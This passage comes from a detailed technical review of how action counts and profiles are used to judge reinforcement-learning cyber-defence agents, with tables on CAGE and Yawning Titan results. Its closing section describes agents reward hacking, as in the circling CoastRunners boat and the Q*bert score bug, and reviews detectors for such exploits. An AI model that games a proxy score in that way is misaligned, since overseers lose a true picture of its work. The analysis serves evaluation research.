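|---|---|---|
| Sleep | −6,650 | 1,420 |
| PPO with action waiting and shaped rewards | −6,300 | 940 |
| Random | −5,150 | 1,049 |
| PPO | −2,825 | 912 |
| TERLA, five policies | −2,773 | 917 |
| TERLA, one policy copied | −2,048 | 799 |

The 52-point difference between the five separate TERLA policies and ordinary PPO is less than half its standard error of about 129, so these data don't show that either performed better. The single TERLA policy scored 725 points higher than the five separate ones, a difference of about six standard errors, although another training run could change this result.

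PPO with waiting and shaped rewards scored 1,150 points worse than random play. Its action profile was weighted towards Restore and blocking traffic, while ordinary PPO learned to use both less. The shaped reward may explain this, because it penalises attacker sessions and unreliable services but has no explicit penalty for a Restore or for cutting users off from a service in another zone. Training therefore penalises both actions less than the evaluation does.

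Frequent use of Restore was not enough to identify the bad policy, however. TERLA trained on the same shaped reward and also used Restore more than any other action, yet it scored 3,500 points better. Dudman and Bull attribute the difference to targeting, since TERLA's rule applies each Restore to the machine with the strongest signs of compromise. TERLA also can't block traffic, which could explain part of its advantage. Retraining the failed policy without the blocking actions would show how much of the advantage this explains.

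### Did TERLA really act less?

TERLA acted on 6–7% of steps and ordinary PPO on about a third. Dudman and Bull concluded that TERLA was more efficient because it achieved the same defence with fewer actions. They left Sleep and Monitor out of their chart and didn't state whether the shares shown for the other actions counted requested or executed actions.

For TERLA, the numbers of actions requested and carried out are practically the same, because its policy receives no observations while a defender is busy. PPO's policy does receive them, so the meaning of its "third" depends on which actions are counted.

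If the shares count executed actions, PPO's defenders started an action on a third of steps. With actions lasting three steps on average, they would have been busy the whole time. TERLA's defenders used Restore most often, so assuming their actions lasted four steps on average, they would have been working on about a quarter of steps, rather than "dormant" on all but 6–7%.

If the shares count requests, some of PPO's requests never ran. Suppose it makes a request on each step with probability q, regardless of whether it is busy, and each action lasts d steps. The share of steps on which an action starts is then

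q / (1 + q(d − 1)).

With q = ⅓ and d = 3, this gives 20%. If PPO instead tended to repeat a request until the action finished, only one request in three would start an action, and the share would be 11%. If it requested only Restores and repeated each one for all five steps, it would start an action on 6.7% of steps, the same as TERLA, but this is unlikely because PPO learned to restore sparingly.

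TERLA therefore probably started fewer actions than PPO. PPO may have started five times as many, as the published shares suggest, or less than twice as many.

The total height of the random policy's bars, excluding any for Sleep and Monitor, shows whether a chart counts actions requested or actions carried out. A defender of one zone has 82 actions to choose from: four on each of 16 machine slots, eight blocks, eight allows, Sleep and Monitor. If it chooses uniformly at random on every step, it requests something other than Sleep or Monitor 98% of the time. It could start such an action on only about half of steps, even if requests aimed at empty slots end at once.

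### Profiles by mission phase

Dudman and Bull also plotted the actions over the course of an episode. PPO behaved much the same throughout. Both versions of TERLA used fewer Analyses and Removes in later phases, and the single policy also used more Restores from the second phase onwards. The shaped reward doesn't depend on the phase, but the policies can observe the phase, so Dudman and Bull suggest that TERLA learned different strategies for different stages of the mission.

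The phases always come in the same order and last about 167 steps each, so the attacker has had longer to spread by the second phase. As with the Challenge 2 defenders, the mix of actions could change with the situation even if the policy ignored the phase.

An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations by changing only the phase indicator in a recorded observation and checking whether the policy's choice changes. If it doesn't, the profile shifted because the defender met different situations. Either way, the shift did not clearly improve the defence, since the five TERLA policies changed their behaviour more than PPO did but achieved about the same return.

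### Busy defenders that look passive

The extra Sleeps in the record can make an active defender look idle. KEEP, a defender that represents the network as a graph, placed fifth of 14 in the competition. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) charts the actions of KEEP's five policies. One policy analysed machines often, and the other four concentrated on firewall rules.

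Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, described KEEP in almost the opposite way. They called its strategy "passive", with heavy use of Monitor, Sleep and Remove, and with blocking traffic as a last resort. They had retrained KEEP with a new system of messages between defenders, and their chart covers a single episode, so KEEP's behaviour may really have differed.

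Sleep isn't among the actions KEEP can choose. When one of its defenders is busy, KEEP's code sends the simulator a Monitor request, and the simulator drops the request and records Sleep. The same step would count as Monitor in a list of requested actions and as Sleep in a list of executed actions.

In the audit's runs, KEEP completed an average of 77.1 Restores and 102.6 Removes per episode. Each Restore adds four Sleeps to the record and each Remove adds two, for a total of about 514. The five defenders have 2,500 steps between them in an episode, so at least a fifth of KEEP's record consists of Sleeps logged while it was restoring machines or removing intruders.

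Castro and colleagues' own defender, which used a language model, had the reverse problem. To keep it active, they gave it no Sleep option, so it requested an action on every step. They sorted the reasons it gave for 499 choices in one episode into four groups. In one group, of 101 choices, the model requested Analyse while decoys were still being set up. The simulator drops such requests while the defender is busy, so up to a fifth of the model's choices in that episode may have had no effect. Castro and colleagues suggested that a Sleep option could help while actions are in progress.

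Action durations also make it harder to match actions to situations. In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues removed Sleep from their analysis and identified the action that trained defenders chose most at each stage of an attack. Defenders tended to respond more strongly once the attacker had access to a machine, but they still analysed often after the attacker gained root access, which the researchers considered a poor response. They found no consistent correlation between the defenders' actions and the attacker's activity.

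Some of the mismatch could come from timing, because the simulator records an action on the step when it finishes. Escalating to root and running an Analyse each take two steps, so a defender could start an Analyse while the attacker has only user-level access and finish it after the attacker has root. An evaluator testing whether the policy responded sensibly should compare each action with the situation when the defender chose it. Keeping only the most frequent action also hides how often the policy chose the others.

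### Paying for Restores that never happen

The simulator deducts one point from the team for every Restore request, including those it drops, so a policy can lose points for an action that never appears in the record of executed actions. The penalty tables on TTCP's challenge page don't list this deduction.

Rice and colleagues measured the effect on KEEP and on H-MARL Expert, a hierarchical defender that scores higher. Both normally check whether a defender is busy before making a request. The researchers ran the same 100 episodes with this check on and off, without retraining the policies.

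| | KEEP | H-MARL |
|---|---|---|
| Return with busy check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Return without busy check | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Points lost | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Restore requests per episode with check | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Restore requests per episode without check | 180.91 | 183.18 |

For H-MARL, the executed actions were identical on every step of all 100 episodes, and the network went through the same attacks and repairs. The score still fell by 145.98 points because the policy requested 145.98 more Restores per episode. For KEEP, the extra requests account for 103.45 points, and the small remaining difference is within the noise. KEEP's executed actions changed because extra requests use up random numbers, which alters its later choices.

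Removing the check changes H-MARL's action profile only if requested actions are counted. On 1,289 of 2,500 steps, H-MARL requested Sleep with the check and another action without it. The total variation distance between its two request profiles is therefore 0.52, while the distance between its two executed profiles is zero. The executed actions alone cannot explain the lower score, and a reader who saw only the requests might think that H-MARL had become a far more active defender.

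The charge also affects comparisons between policies that behave well. It makes up 41% of KEEP's loss and 27% of H-MARL's. KEEP restored more often, which accounts for 40.3 of the 50.9 points between them. Some of KEEP's Restores prevented other losses, so it would not necessarily have done better by restoring less.

Dudman and Bull's comparison may contain the same effect. Their ordinary PPO had no busy check, so if as few as 52 of its Restore requests per episode were dropped, the penalties for them would account for TERLA's entire lead. The penalties would be larger for the random baseline, whose five defenders would request about 490 Restores per episode if they drew evenly from their action lists on every step. Those penalties would make up nearly a tenth of the baseline's loss.

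TERLA may have used few actions partly because it left a lot of useful work undone. The better version of TERLA lost 2,048 points per episode, while H-MARL lost about 136. H-MARL was busy on 1,308 of its 2,500 steps. Given its 37 Restores and the lengths of the other actions, it must have started an action on at least a quarter of steps, around four times TERLA's share.

Researchers can check published tables against the action durations and the one-point penalty for each Restore. Rice and colleagues did this for HC-MARL, a 2026 system with seven defenders. Its table lists 2,265 Sleeps per episode, and the durations of its other actions would produce 2,257, so the table almost certainly counts executed actions. The table also lists 232.5 Restores per episode, which would lose at least 232.5 points, but the reported loss for the same design is only 146.2. Either the reported score leaves out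 the penalty or the scored runs used far fewer Restores than the runs in the table. Dudman and Bull's chart leaves out Sleep, so researchers can't apply the Sleep check to it.

### A rule that was right more often and scored lower

A higher share of correct Restores doesn't necessarily improve the score. Rice and colleagues wrote a rule that reads the simulator's true state and requests a Restore whenever a defender owns a compromised machine. When the defender owns none, KEEP chooses the action as usual. They counted a Restore as correct if the attacker was on the machine just before the Restore finished. Under the rule, 65.2% of executed Restores were correct, compared with 45.6% for KEEP alone. The rule's figure is below 100% mainly because KEEP still chose 35% of the Restores.

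When the rule ignored whether defenders were busy, its average return was −520.29, about 333 points worse than KEEP's. It issued 401.8 requests per episode, of which the simulator executed only about 74. When it waited for each defender to become free, its return was −192.84. The executed actions were the same in both versions, so the 327-point difference came entirely from the penalty for dropped requests.

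Even the version that waited did no better than KEEP, within the margin of error, although it carried out about twice as many correct Restores. Excluding the penalty for Restores, it scored about 31 points more than KEEP, but it lost about 37 more points to the penalty because of its additional Restores. A table that gives the percentage of correct Restores should therefore also give their number.

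The percentage also depends on what counts as correct and when the machine's true state is read. If a Restore is correct whenever the defender has seen an alert about the machine since last cleaning it, KEEP's figure rises from 45.6% to 71.6% for the same Restores. Rice and colleagues initially read the true state after each Restore had cleaned the machine, which made nearly all successful Restores look wrong and put KEEP's figure below 1%.

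Dropped requests can also distort a comparison between strategies, and in one test they made decoys look more harmful. The researchers ran two hand-written strategies, one with decoys and one without, against a strong attacker and with a similar supervising rule. The strategy with decoys scored 243.6 points worse when requests could be dropped, but only 40.7 points worse when all requests waited for a free defender. In the first case, it requested 772.5 decoys per episode and the simulator set up only 203.7, while its busy defenders also missed many of the supervisor's Restores.

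### Random seeds behind the scores and profiles

The official evaluation script fixes the random seed of the simulated network but not that of the policy. KEEP samples its actions from the probabilities it has learned, so it can play the same episode differently each time. Rice and colleagues repeated the evaluation with several policy seeds and found that this sampling caused 88.9% of the variation in KEEP's episode scores. The standard error of an average over 100 episodes was about 6.3 points. Two evaluations of the same policy differed by as much as 14.9 points, more than the 4.65 points between the top two entries on the leaderboard.

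A policy can also run in greedy mode, where it always takes its most probable action. KEEP scored −552.22 in greedy mode, compared with −187.32 when it sampled actions according to their probabilities. The mode can also change the action profile substantially. If a policy gives Analyse a probability of 60% and Restore 40% in some situation, it will restore there 40% of the time when sampling and never in greedy mode.

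When KEEP's own copy of the evaluation script runs 100 episodes across 12 parallel processes, the run contains at most 12 different scenarios, so its action shares would be much less certain than shares from 100 different scenarios. The researchers know of no published score that this affected.

They also found that KEEP's training program started all 25 of its parallel environments from one seed and learned from only five of the 25 episodes it generated for each update. They fixed the seeding and retrained KEEP from three different seeds, for 2,000 updates each. The average returns were −317, −219 and −190, compared with −191 for the released policy. An action profile from one of these runs may not describe the others.

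A separate comparison tested the busy check during training, with four pairs of runs. The policies trained without the check were ahead after 100 updates in every pair, but behind from 200 updates until the comparison ended at 400. By then, the average returns were −458 for policies trained with the check and −708 for those trained without it, when both used it in evaluation. If PPO responds similarly, action waiting probably didn't make Dudman and Bull's modified version worse than random, and the shaped reward is the more likely cause.

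### What authors should disclose

Rice and colleagues examined five published sets of results for Challenge 4. None fully identified the software, sampling, scoring criterion and attacker behind its numbers. The researchers recommend that authors disclose five things:

- **Artifact:** the exact policy file and code version, and whether the policy is the released one or a retrained copy.
- **Sampling and spread:** whether the policy draws its actions or runs greedily, the seeds for the policy and the environment, the number of episodes, and what any "±" measures.
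- **Criterion and scenario:** what the authors scored, by what rule and in which scenario. For a percentage of correct actions, they should state what they compared the actions with.
- **Adversary:** which attacker the defenders faced.
- **Counting:** whether action counts are requests or executed actions, which record they come from, how many Restores the policy requested and how many ran, and whether every defender's requests went through the part of the simulator that applies the charge.

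The last item could be three columns for each action. For KEEP's Restores, they would show 77.46 requests, 77.1 completed actions and about 386 steps occupied per episode. The first two figures nearly match because KEEP waits until its defenders are free, and the small difference comes from Restores still running when the episode ends. Without the busy check, requests would rise to 180.91 while the other two figures barely changed, which would show that the simulator had dropped more than half of the requests.

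## Defenders that choose one action almost every time

Even when the counts are correct, an action profile can be hard to interpret if one action fills nearly all of it. A defender that restores a machine on 100% of steps may have stopped responding to its situation, or restoring may be the right action every time. To find out which, an evaluator needs to know the simulator's rules and how well the defender protected the network. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) reported both alongside action counts for hundreds of trained defenders.

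### Five rewards and two turn orders

Most of the defenders worked in Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator that represents a network as connected nodes. Bates and colleagues arranged between 2 and 50 nodes in a line. The attacker enters at one fixed node and can spread only from a node it already holds. On each step it attacks with 90% probability, and its attacks never fail. The defender can scan the network, restore a node or place a decoy.

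The researchers compared five reward functions:

- **Sparse positive (SP)** gives +1 on each step when no node is compromised.
- **Sparse negative (SN)** gives −1 when every node is compromised.
- **Sparse positive-negative (SPN)** combines the two.
- **Dense negative (DN)** gives −1 for each compromised node.
- **Complex dense negative (CDN)** does the same and also charges 0.5 for a Restore and 0.25 for a decoy.

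For each combination of reward, network size and turn order, they trained 25 defenders with PPO and ran each one for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Returns under different rewards aren't comparable, so they counted the most nodes compromised at any moment in each step and used the average as the defender's score. An intrusion therefore counts even if the defender removes it within the same step. The scores in the table are averages over the five network sizes, and lower is better.

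| Reward | Attacker first: Restore | Decoy | Compromised nodes | Defender first: Restore | Decoy | Compromised nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 99.37 | 0.27 |
| SPN | 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 32.71 | 67.29 | 0.61 |
| DN | 88.40 | 11.60 | 4.13 | 59.84 | 39.96 | 2.98 |
| CDN | 81.29 | 18.71 | 5.65 | 41.07 | 57.96 | 3.99 |
| SN | 67.61 | 32.03 | 9.31 | 42.96 | 38.07 | 9.01 |

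Scans make up the remaining actions, except that the printed counts for SN with the defender first add up to only 93.

The most concentrated profiles have the best scores in both turn orders. An average of exactly 100 Restores means that all 125 defenders in that cell restored on every step. Intermediate averages are harder to interpret. SPN's 33 Restores and 67 decoys could come from defenders that each mix the two actions, or from a group in which a third always restore and the rest always place decoys.

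### Why one action can be enough

When the attacker moves first, it takes the entry node on 90% of steps. If the defender then restores that node, the attacker has nowhere to spread from and must start again. The defender can't prevent the intrusion, so the best possible score is 0.90. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) had worked out this limit in an earlier study, *Less is more?*. They gave the same limit for defenders with decoys, which implies that a decoy doesn't last into the next step.

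The defender also cannot tell which steps need a Restore. The simulator reports the network's state at the end of each step, after a successful Restore has erased the intrusion. A perfect defender therefore receives the same clean report before every decision, and its best response is to restore the entry node every time.

When the defender moves first, a Restore comes too early to remove that step's intrusion. Restoring on every step would still limit the attacker to one node, for a score of 0.90. A decoy stops the attack before it succeeds, so placing one on every step scores 0.

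The 0.63 Restores in the SP row probably come from defenders that failed. SP defenders had a perfect score of 0 in every network of up to 20 nodes. With 50 nodes, 23 of 25 were perfect and the average was 1.36 compromised nodes, so the other two must have averaged about 17. If those two made all the Restores, they restored on about 39% of steps, and the only two defenders that failed also had the most varied profiles.

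Using a variety of actions is also a bad sign when the attacker moves first. The attacker takes 0.9 nodes per step on average and each Restore cleans one, so a defender that restores on fewer than 90% of steps can't keep up in a large network. The DN and CDN defenders restored on an average of 88% and 81% of steps. These averages include some perfect defenders, so the rest restored even less often.

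A wasted step usually puts the defender one node behind, and it can't catch up until the attacker idles, which takes ten steps on average. Under the CDN reward, skipping a Restore saves half a point but loses about nine.

### The best constant policy

An evaluator should compare these defenders with the best constant policy, which is a stronger use of the Const baseline from the Atari study. To find that policy, the evaluator runs each available action with each available target as a policy that only repeats that choice. The evaluator should pick the best one on one set of episodes and score it on another, because the best of many candidates leads partly by luck.

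A concentrated policy that only matches the best constant policy has shown no benefit from responding to its situation. This is a fault only if a better policy exists. The SP defenders are not at fault when the attacker goes first, because 0.90 is the known limit.

The DN defenders fail the same comparison when scored by their own reward. Always restoring the entry node leaves no nodes compromised at the end of any step, which earns the maximum return of 0. The trained defenders averaged 4.13 compromised nodes at the worst moment of a step and could clean at most one, so they averaged at least 3.13 at the end of a step and a return of −313 or worse. For CDN, the constant policy returns −50, and the trained defenders averaged −465 or worse.

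Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards can steer training towards poor policies. Here the dense rewards favour the same constant policy as the sparse ones, so the problem lies in how PPO learned from them. The training algorithm matters too. When the defender moved first and was trained with DQN, another common algorithm, DN defenders averaged 0.77 compromised nodes and SP defenders averaged 2.12.

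A constant policy that is optimal in the simulator may still be useless on a real network. Restoring the entry machine on every step would make it nearly impossible to work on, but the score would not reflect this because it counts only compromised nodes. *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (Andrew, Spillard and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Yawning Titan, penalised defensive actions "to avoid trivial solutions" such as disconnecting every node. By the estimate above, such a penalty would make skipping a Restore worthwhile only if it were about nine points, but in CDN it is 0.5.

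### Changing a rule that should change the answer

A second test is to change a rule, such as turn order, so that a different action becomes correct, and see whether the profile changes too. Between the two turn orders, the SP profile shifted by a total variation distance of 0.99, almost the maximum of 1. The DN profile shifted by only 0.29 and the CDN profile by 0.40, although the best action changed just as completely for them.

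Bates and colleagues trained new defenders for each turn order, so this result describes the training method. A trained SP defender would probably not adapt to a different turn order. One that always restores would score 0.90 when the defender moves first, although 0 is possible. One that always places decoys would never remove an attacker that moved first, and would lose a 50-node network in about 56 steps. Calling either policy degenerate for this would be unfair unless its observations showed the turn order.

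A defender can perform poorly even when its action profile shifts in the right direction. In a third version, the two turn orders alternated from step to step, with the first chosen at random, so the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row. SP defenders then restored on 59% of steps and placed decoys on 41%, a plausible mix for a game that rewards both actions. They averaged 0.99 compromised nodes in the 10-node network but 26.98 in the 50-node network. The published action percentages are averages over both the successful and the failed cases.

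It also helps to check that a defender's action profile stays the same when the best defence hasn't changed. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) trained defenders that could deploy a decoy, remove one or do nothing. They described the attacker as "stealthy" or "aggressive", but this changed only the rewards, and the attacker followed the same script throughout. One type of defender, "proactive-v2", deployed decoys on 34.2% of steps in the stealthy version and 22.4% in the aggressive one, a shift that came from the rewards.

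More decoys didn't improve protection either. In the aggressive version, proactive-v1 defenders earned 20 points for each decoy and deployed them on 39.5% of steps. The attacker needed more than 12 steps to do its first damage in 95% of episodes, compared with 15 steps against proactive-v2. That gap is uncertain because the 5% of episodes with the earliest damage amounts to only two or three out of 50.

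### The same action on different machines

A defender that chooses Restore 100% of the time has a constant policy only if it always restores the same node. Acuto, Maskell and D. (2023) report in *Defending the unknown* that the number of choices in Yawning Titan grows with the number of nodes, because the defender picks a node as well as an action. In a 50-node network, "Restore" therefore covers 50 different choices.

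The turn order alternates, so the attacker sometimes moves twice in a row. When it does, it usually takes the entry node and then the next one. A defender that can only scan or restore then has to clean both, one at a time. With perfect play, the attacker holds an average of 0.9 nodes at the worst moment of a step when the defender goes first and 1.8 when the attacker goes first, for an overall average of 1.35. SP and SPN defenders scored exactly 1.35 in the 10-node network.

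A defender needs to restore on nearly every step and choose the right node each time to reach 1.35. A defender that restored only the entry node would have the same profile by action type, but the attacker would keep the second node and spread along the line from there.

Bates and colleagues also trained defenders against the B-line attacker in MiniCAGE, a fast, corrected version of the CAGE Challenge 2 simulator. Here, SP requires the attacker to stay within the user machines, SN penalises only disruption of the operational server, and the default is the competition's own reward. The researchers split the Restores by the part of the network targeted. The table gives averages per 100-step episode, except for compromised machines, which it averages per step. "Takeovers" counts how often the attacker gained privileged access to an enterprise machine or the operational server.

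| Reward | All Restores | User machines | Enterprise machines | Operational server | Compromised machines | Takeovers | Disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 66.33 | 62.93 | 3.01 | 0.38 | 1.29 | 1.64 | 0.28 |
| SPN | 75.18 | 62.86 | 5.18 | 7.15 | 1.35 | 6.66 | 2.56 |
| Default | 85.58 | 16.31 | 57.36 | 11.91 | 1.41 | 29.92 | 0.03 |
| SN | 28.60 | 6.67 | 4.76 | 17.17 | 2.77 | 13.80 | 4.93 |

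The SP and default defenders both mostly restore, so their profiles look fairly similar when actions are counted by type. But SP defenders aimed 95% of their Restores at user machines, while default defenders aimed 67% of theirs at enterprise machines. Splitting the Restores by location raises their contribution to the total variation distance between the two profiles from 0.10 to 0.56.

Bates and colleagues attribute the difference to the default reward, which subtracts one point for each Restore. A Restore takes ten steps to make up that point on a user machine but only one on an enterprise machine. But the attacker has to pass through the user machines to reach anything else, and the SP defenders mostly stopped it there.

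The better policy depends on what the network's owner wants to protect. SP defenders allowed far fewer takeovers, but they allowed more than one disruption of the operational server every four episodes, compared with about one every 33 for default defenders. SP defenders were also less consistent, and in the worst 5% of cases they averaged 3.11 compromised machines, compared with 2.02 for default defenders. This weakens the paper's general claim that sparse rewards lower the risk.

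The defenders trained on the default reward were the most concentrated, choosing Restore on 86% of steps, and they scored poorly on that reward. They lost about 99 points per episode, 86 of them from the penalty for Restores. Cardiff's winning entry lost 13.8 against the same attacker in the original simulator. Bates and colleagues didn't tune the training settings, so they compared sparse rewards with a weak example of what the default reward can produce.

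The split by location still doesn't show whether a defender kept restoring one machine. It would be useful to compare the default defenders with a policy that restores Enterprise 2, the server on every route to the operational server, on all 100 steps. That policy would lose 100 points from Restores alone, about as much as the default defenders lost in total. Running it would show whether it also kept the attacker out, and so how much the default defenders gained by varying their actions.

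### Optimistic and pessimistic defenders

An earlier experiment in a modified Yawning Titan shows that a profile may change little even when results differ. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) trained defenders on 50-node networks against attackers that were learning at the same time. The "optimistic" defender faced an attacker that could see only the nodes it held and their neighbours, while the "pessimistic" defender's attacker had all the information the defender had. The simulator also produced false alarms.

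| Action | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.4% | 0% |
| Scan | 3.19% | 3.22% |
| Reduce vulnerability | 20.68% | 16.1% |
| Make node safe | 41.33% | 38.83% |
| Restore | 33.4% | 41.85% |

The optimistic defender performed better on average across the evaluations, although each defender did relatively better in the setting it had trained for. Their action profiles are only 0.08 apart in total variation distance, and neither is concentrated on one action.

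Galinkin and colleagues attribute the result to what each defender learned to expect. The well-informed attacker won so often in training that the pessimistic defender learned to limit its losses and stopped trying to win. It relied more on Restore, the action with the largest penalty, and the researchers conclude that it overreacted to false alarms. The action shares fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they don't show how many Restores followed a false alarm. The comparison also appears to use only one trained defender per setting, so chance differences in training could account for part of the gap.

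They multiplied all the action costs by a common factor and found that the learned policy stayed stable. This is a weak test of whether the defender responds to costs, because the actions keep the same order by cost, with Restore still the highest. Giving Restore a lower cost than the two hardening actions would be more informative.

The order of actions on each node may matter as much as their shares. "Reduce vulnerability" and "Make node safe" harden a node against attack, but Restore returns it to its original state, which removes the hardening. Restoring a node and then making it safe leaves it clean and protected, while the reverse order leaves it clean but exposed, and the action profile is the same in both cases. The pessimistic defender made about 76 Restores for every 100 hardening actions, against 54 for the optimistic one, so it may have removed more of its own hardening. Counting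 the Restores used on hardened nodes would test this directly.

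## Detecting scoring exploits from action distributions

Even a policy that responds to its situation can collect points without doing the task. Researchers usually call this kind of scoring exploit "reward hacking". They call the score that the agent maximises the proxy reward, and the outcome its designers wanted the true reward. If exploits detectably change an agent's choice of actions, evaluators could find them without measuring the true reward, which is often expensive or impossible to observe.

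### Two exploits in video games

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

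OpenAI didn't publish an action profile for the boat. It might well have looked unusual, because a circling boat turns mostly in one direction, while a winding course requires turns in both. But a reader would need the profile of a racing boat for comparison, and a course that bends mostly one way would produce a similar imbalance. Checking whether the boat finished the race is a much clearer test.

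*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes the second exploit. The researchers trained game-playing networks with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network's weights and averages the versions that score best. In Q*bert, a character completes levels by jumping between platforms. One agent finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, the game didn't advance to the next level, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The researchers didn't know what caused the bug.

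They published no action shares either. If the jumps were as random as they looked, the agent's profile would be close to that of the uniform random policy, and a reader might think the agent was untrained. The profile might also be close to that of an honest player, who has to jump in every direction to complete a level.

The profile would also depend heavily on how the evaluator combined the episodes. The same network triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 evaluation runs. Its average score appears to be the 263,242 in the paper's results, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Eight scores near 987,000 and 22 near zero would give roughly those figures. If the exploit runs lasted the maximum 25,000 steps and the others ended after 1,000, the exploit runs would make up 90% of the steps in a pooled profile but have only 27% of the weight in an average over episodes.

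Another Q*bert agent repeatedly waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, and the points for killing it were enough to earn back the lost life. The agent's action profile might favour the jumps that lead off the edge, but counts of completed levels and lost lives would show the exploit far more clearly.

In the same experiments, a Seaquest agent dived to the bottom and fired left and right until its oxygen ran out. It was just playing badly, but its action profile would probably look more suspicious than that of the agent that triggered the Q*bert bug.

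### Comparing choices with a trusted policy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested detection systematically. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulators, covering road traffic, COVID-19 restrictions, insulin doses and the Atari game River Raid. Five of the nine led to policies with a low true reward. In four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly as the networks got larger.

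One of these cases involves cars merging onto a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is average speed. Small networks merge their car into the traffic, while larger networks stop it on the ramp. Stopping raises the average speed because most of the cars are on the highway and never have to slow down, but it leaves the people on the ramp stuck.

Pan and colleagues built a set of five detection tasks, four on traffic and one on COVID-19. Each task has a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable though not optimal, and 10 to 23 other policies to classify. The detectors work as follows:

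1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator.
2. At regular intervals, record the probability it gives to each action in the current situation.
3. Compute the probabilities that the trusted policy would give in that same situation.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
5. Summarise the distances over the run, either by their mean or by their range (the largest minus the smallest).

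For the distance, they used either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, which they define for a list of actions as

H(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ (√P(a) − √Q(a))².

Both are 0 when the choices are identical. A traffic policy had 135 comparisons, one every ten steps in five runs of 270 steps. A COVID-19 policy had 6,400, one for each day in 32 runs of 200 days.

These detectors use information that an action profile leaves out. In the intrusion example, the defender that restores on the 10 intrusion steps and the one that restores on 10 quiet steps have the same profile, but a same-state comparison would show that they disagree on 20% of steps. It would also show that a single defender makes the same choices against two attackers when the states are the same, even if its profiles against them differ. Competition organisers could run this comparison because they have the submitted policies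 and the simulator, but someone with only the published action shares could not.

### How well the 2022 detectors worked

The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
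|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed monitored only near the merge | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The samples are also very small. The bottleneck task has 9 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, which make 27 pairs, so 88.9% means the detector put 24 pairs in the right order. Ranking one acceptable policy differently could have changed the result by up to 33 percentage points.

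Pan and colleagues also reported F-1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. They gave each detector its best possible alarm threshold. A detector that flags every policy, much like the constant policies in the previous section, is a useful baseline. In the first merging task, it would catch all 7 problematic policies and raise 3 false alarms, for an F-1 of 14/17, or 0.824. All three tested detectors also scored 0.824 on this task. The range detector did no better than the baseline in the second merging task and the bottleneck task either. Overall, 5 of the 15 published F-1 scores are no better than flagging every policy.

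The choice of summary mattered a lot in the COVID-19 task, probably because the problematic policies differed from the trusted one only at certain moments. Larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of an outbreak, which the proxy reward did not penalise. Suppose a policy disagrees completely with the trusted one on 10 of 200 days and agrees on the rest. Its mean distance is 0.05, but its range is 1. A policy that differs by 0.1 every day has a mean distance of 0.1 and a range of 0. An evaluator who doesn't know the exploit in advance can't tell which summary will work.

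The mean distances did little better than guessing on the stopped car, which is harder to explain because the car's behaviour is obvious to anyone watching. The trusted network in that task had only four hidden units. Other acceptable networks may have differed from it as much as the problematic ones did, for harmless reasons. With several trusted policies, an evaluator could measure how much acceptable policies differ from one another and set the alarm threshold above that.

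One of the researchers labelled policies as problematic if their true reward was low compared with that of the others. The labels therefore don't distinguish policies that exploited the proxy from those that simply played badly. The team also left out ambiguous cases, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

In River Raid, the proxy reward favoured staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Some agents used a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely. Because the reward was meant to produce few shots, a very low share of shots would not have pointed to the bug, even in a perfect record of actions.

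### Small changes in choices, large changes in outcomes

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argued in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* that evaluators should compare the states policies visit as well as the actions they choose. The paper, later revised and retitled *Correlated Proxies*, compares two penalties that keep a learning policy close to a trusted one.

The first penalises differences in choices. It adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in each situation that the learning policy reaches:

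(1 − γ) · E[Σₜ γᵗ · KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π_trusted(· | sₜ))].

Here γ is the discount factor. Laidlaw and colleagues call this an action-distribution penalty, but like the 2022 detectors it compares choices in the same states and not action profiles. The second penalises differences between the policies' occupancy measures, written μ, over all pairs of situation and action:

Σₛ,ₐ |μ(s, a) − μ_trusted(s, a)|.

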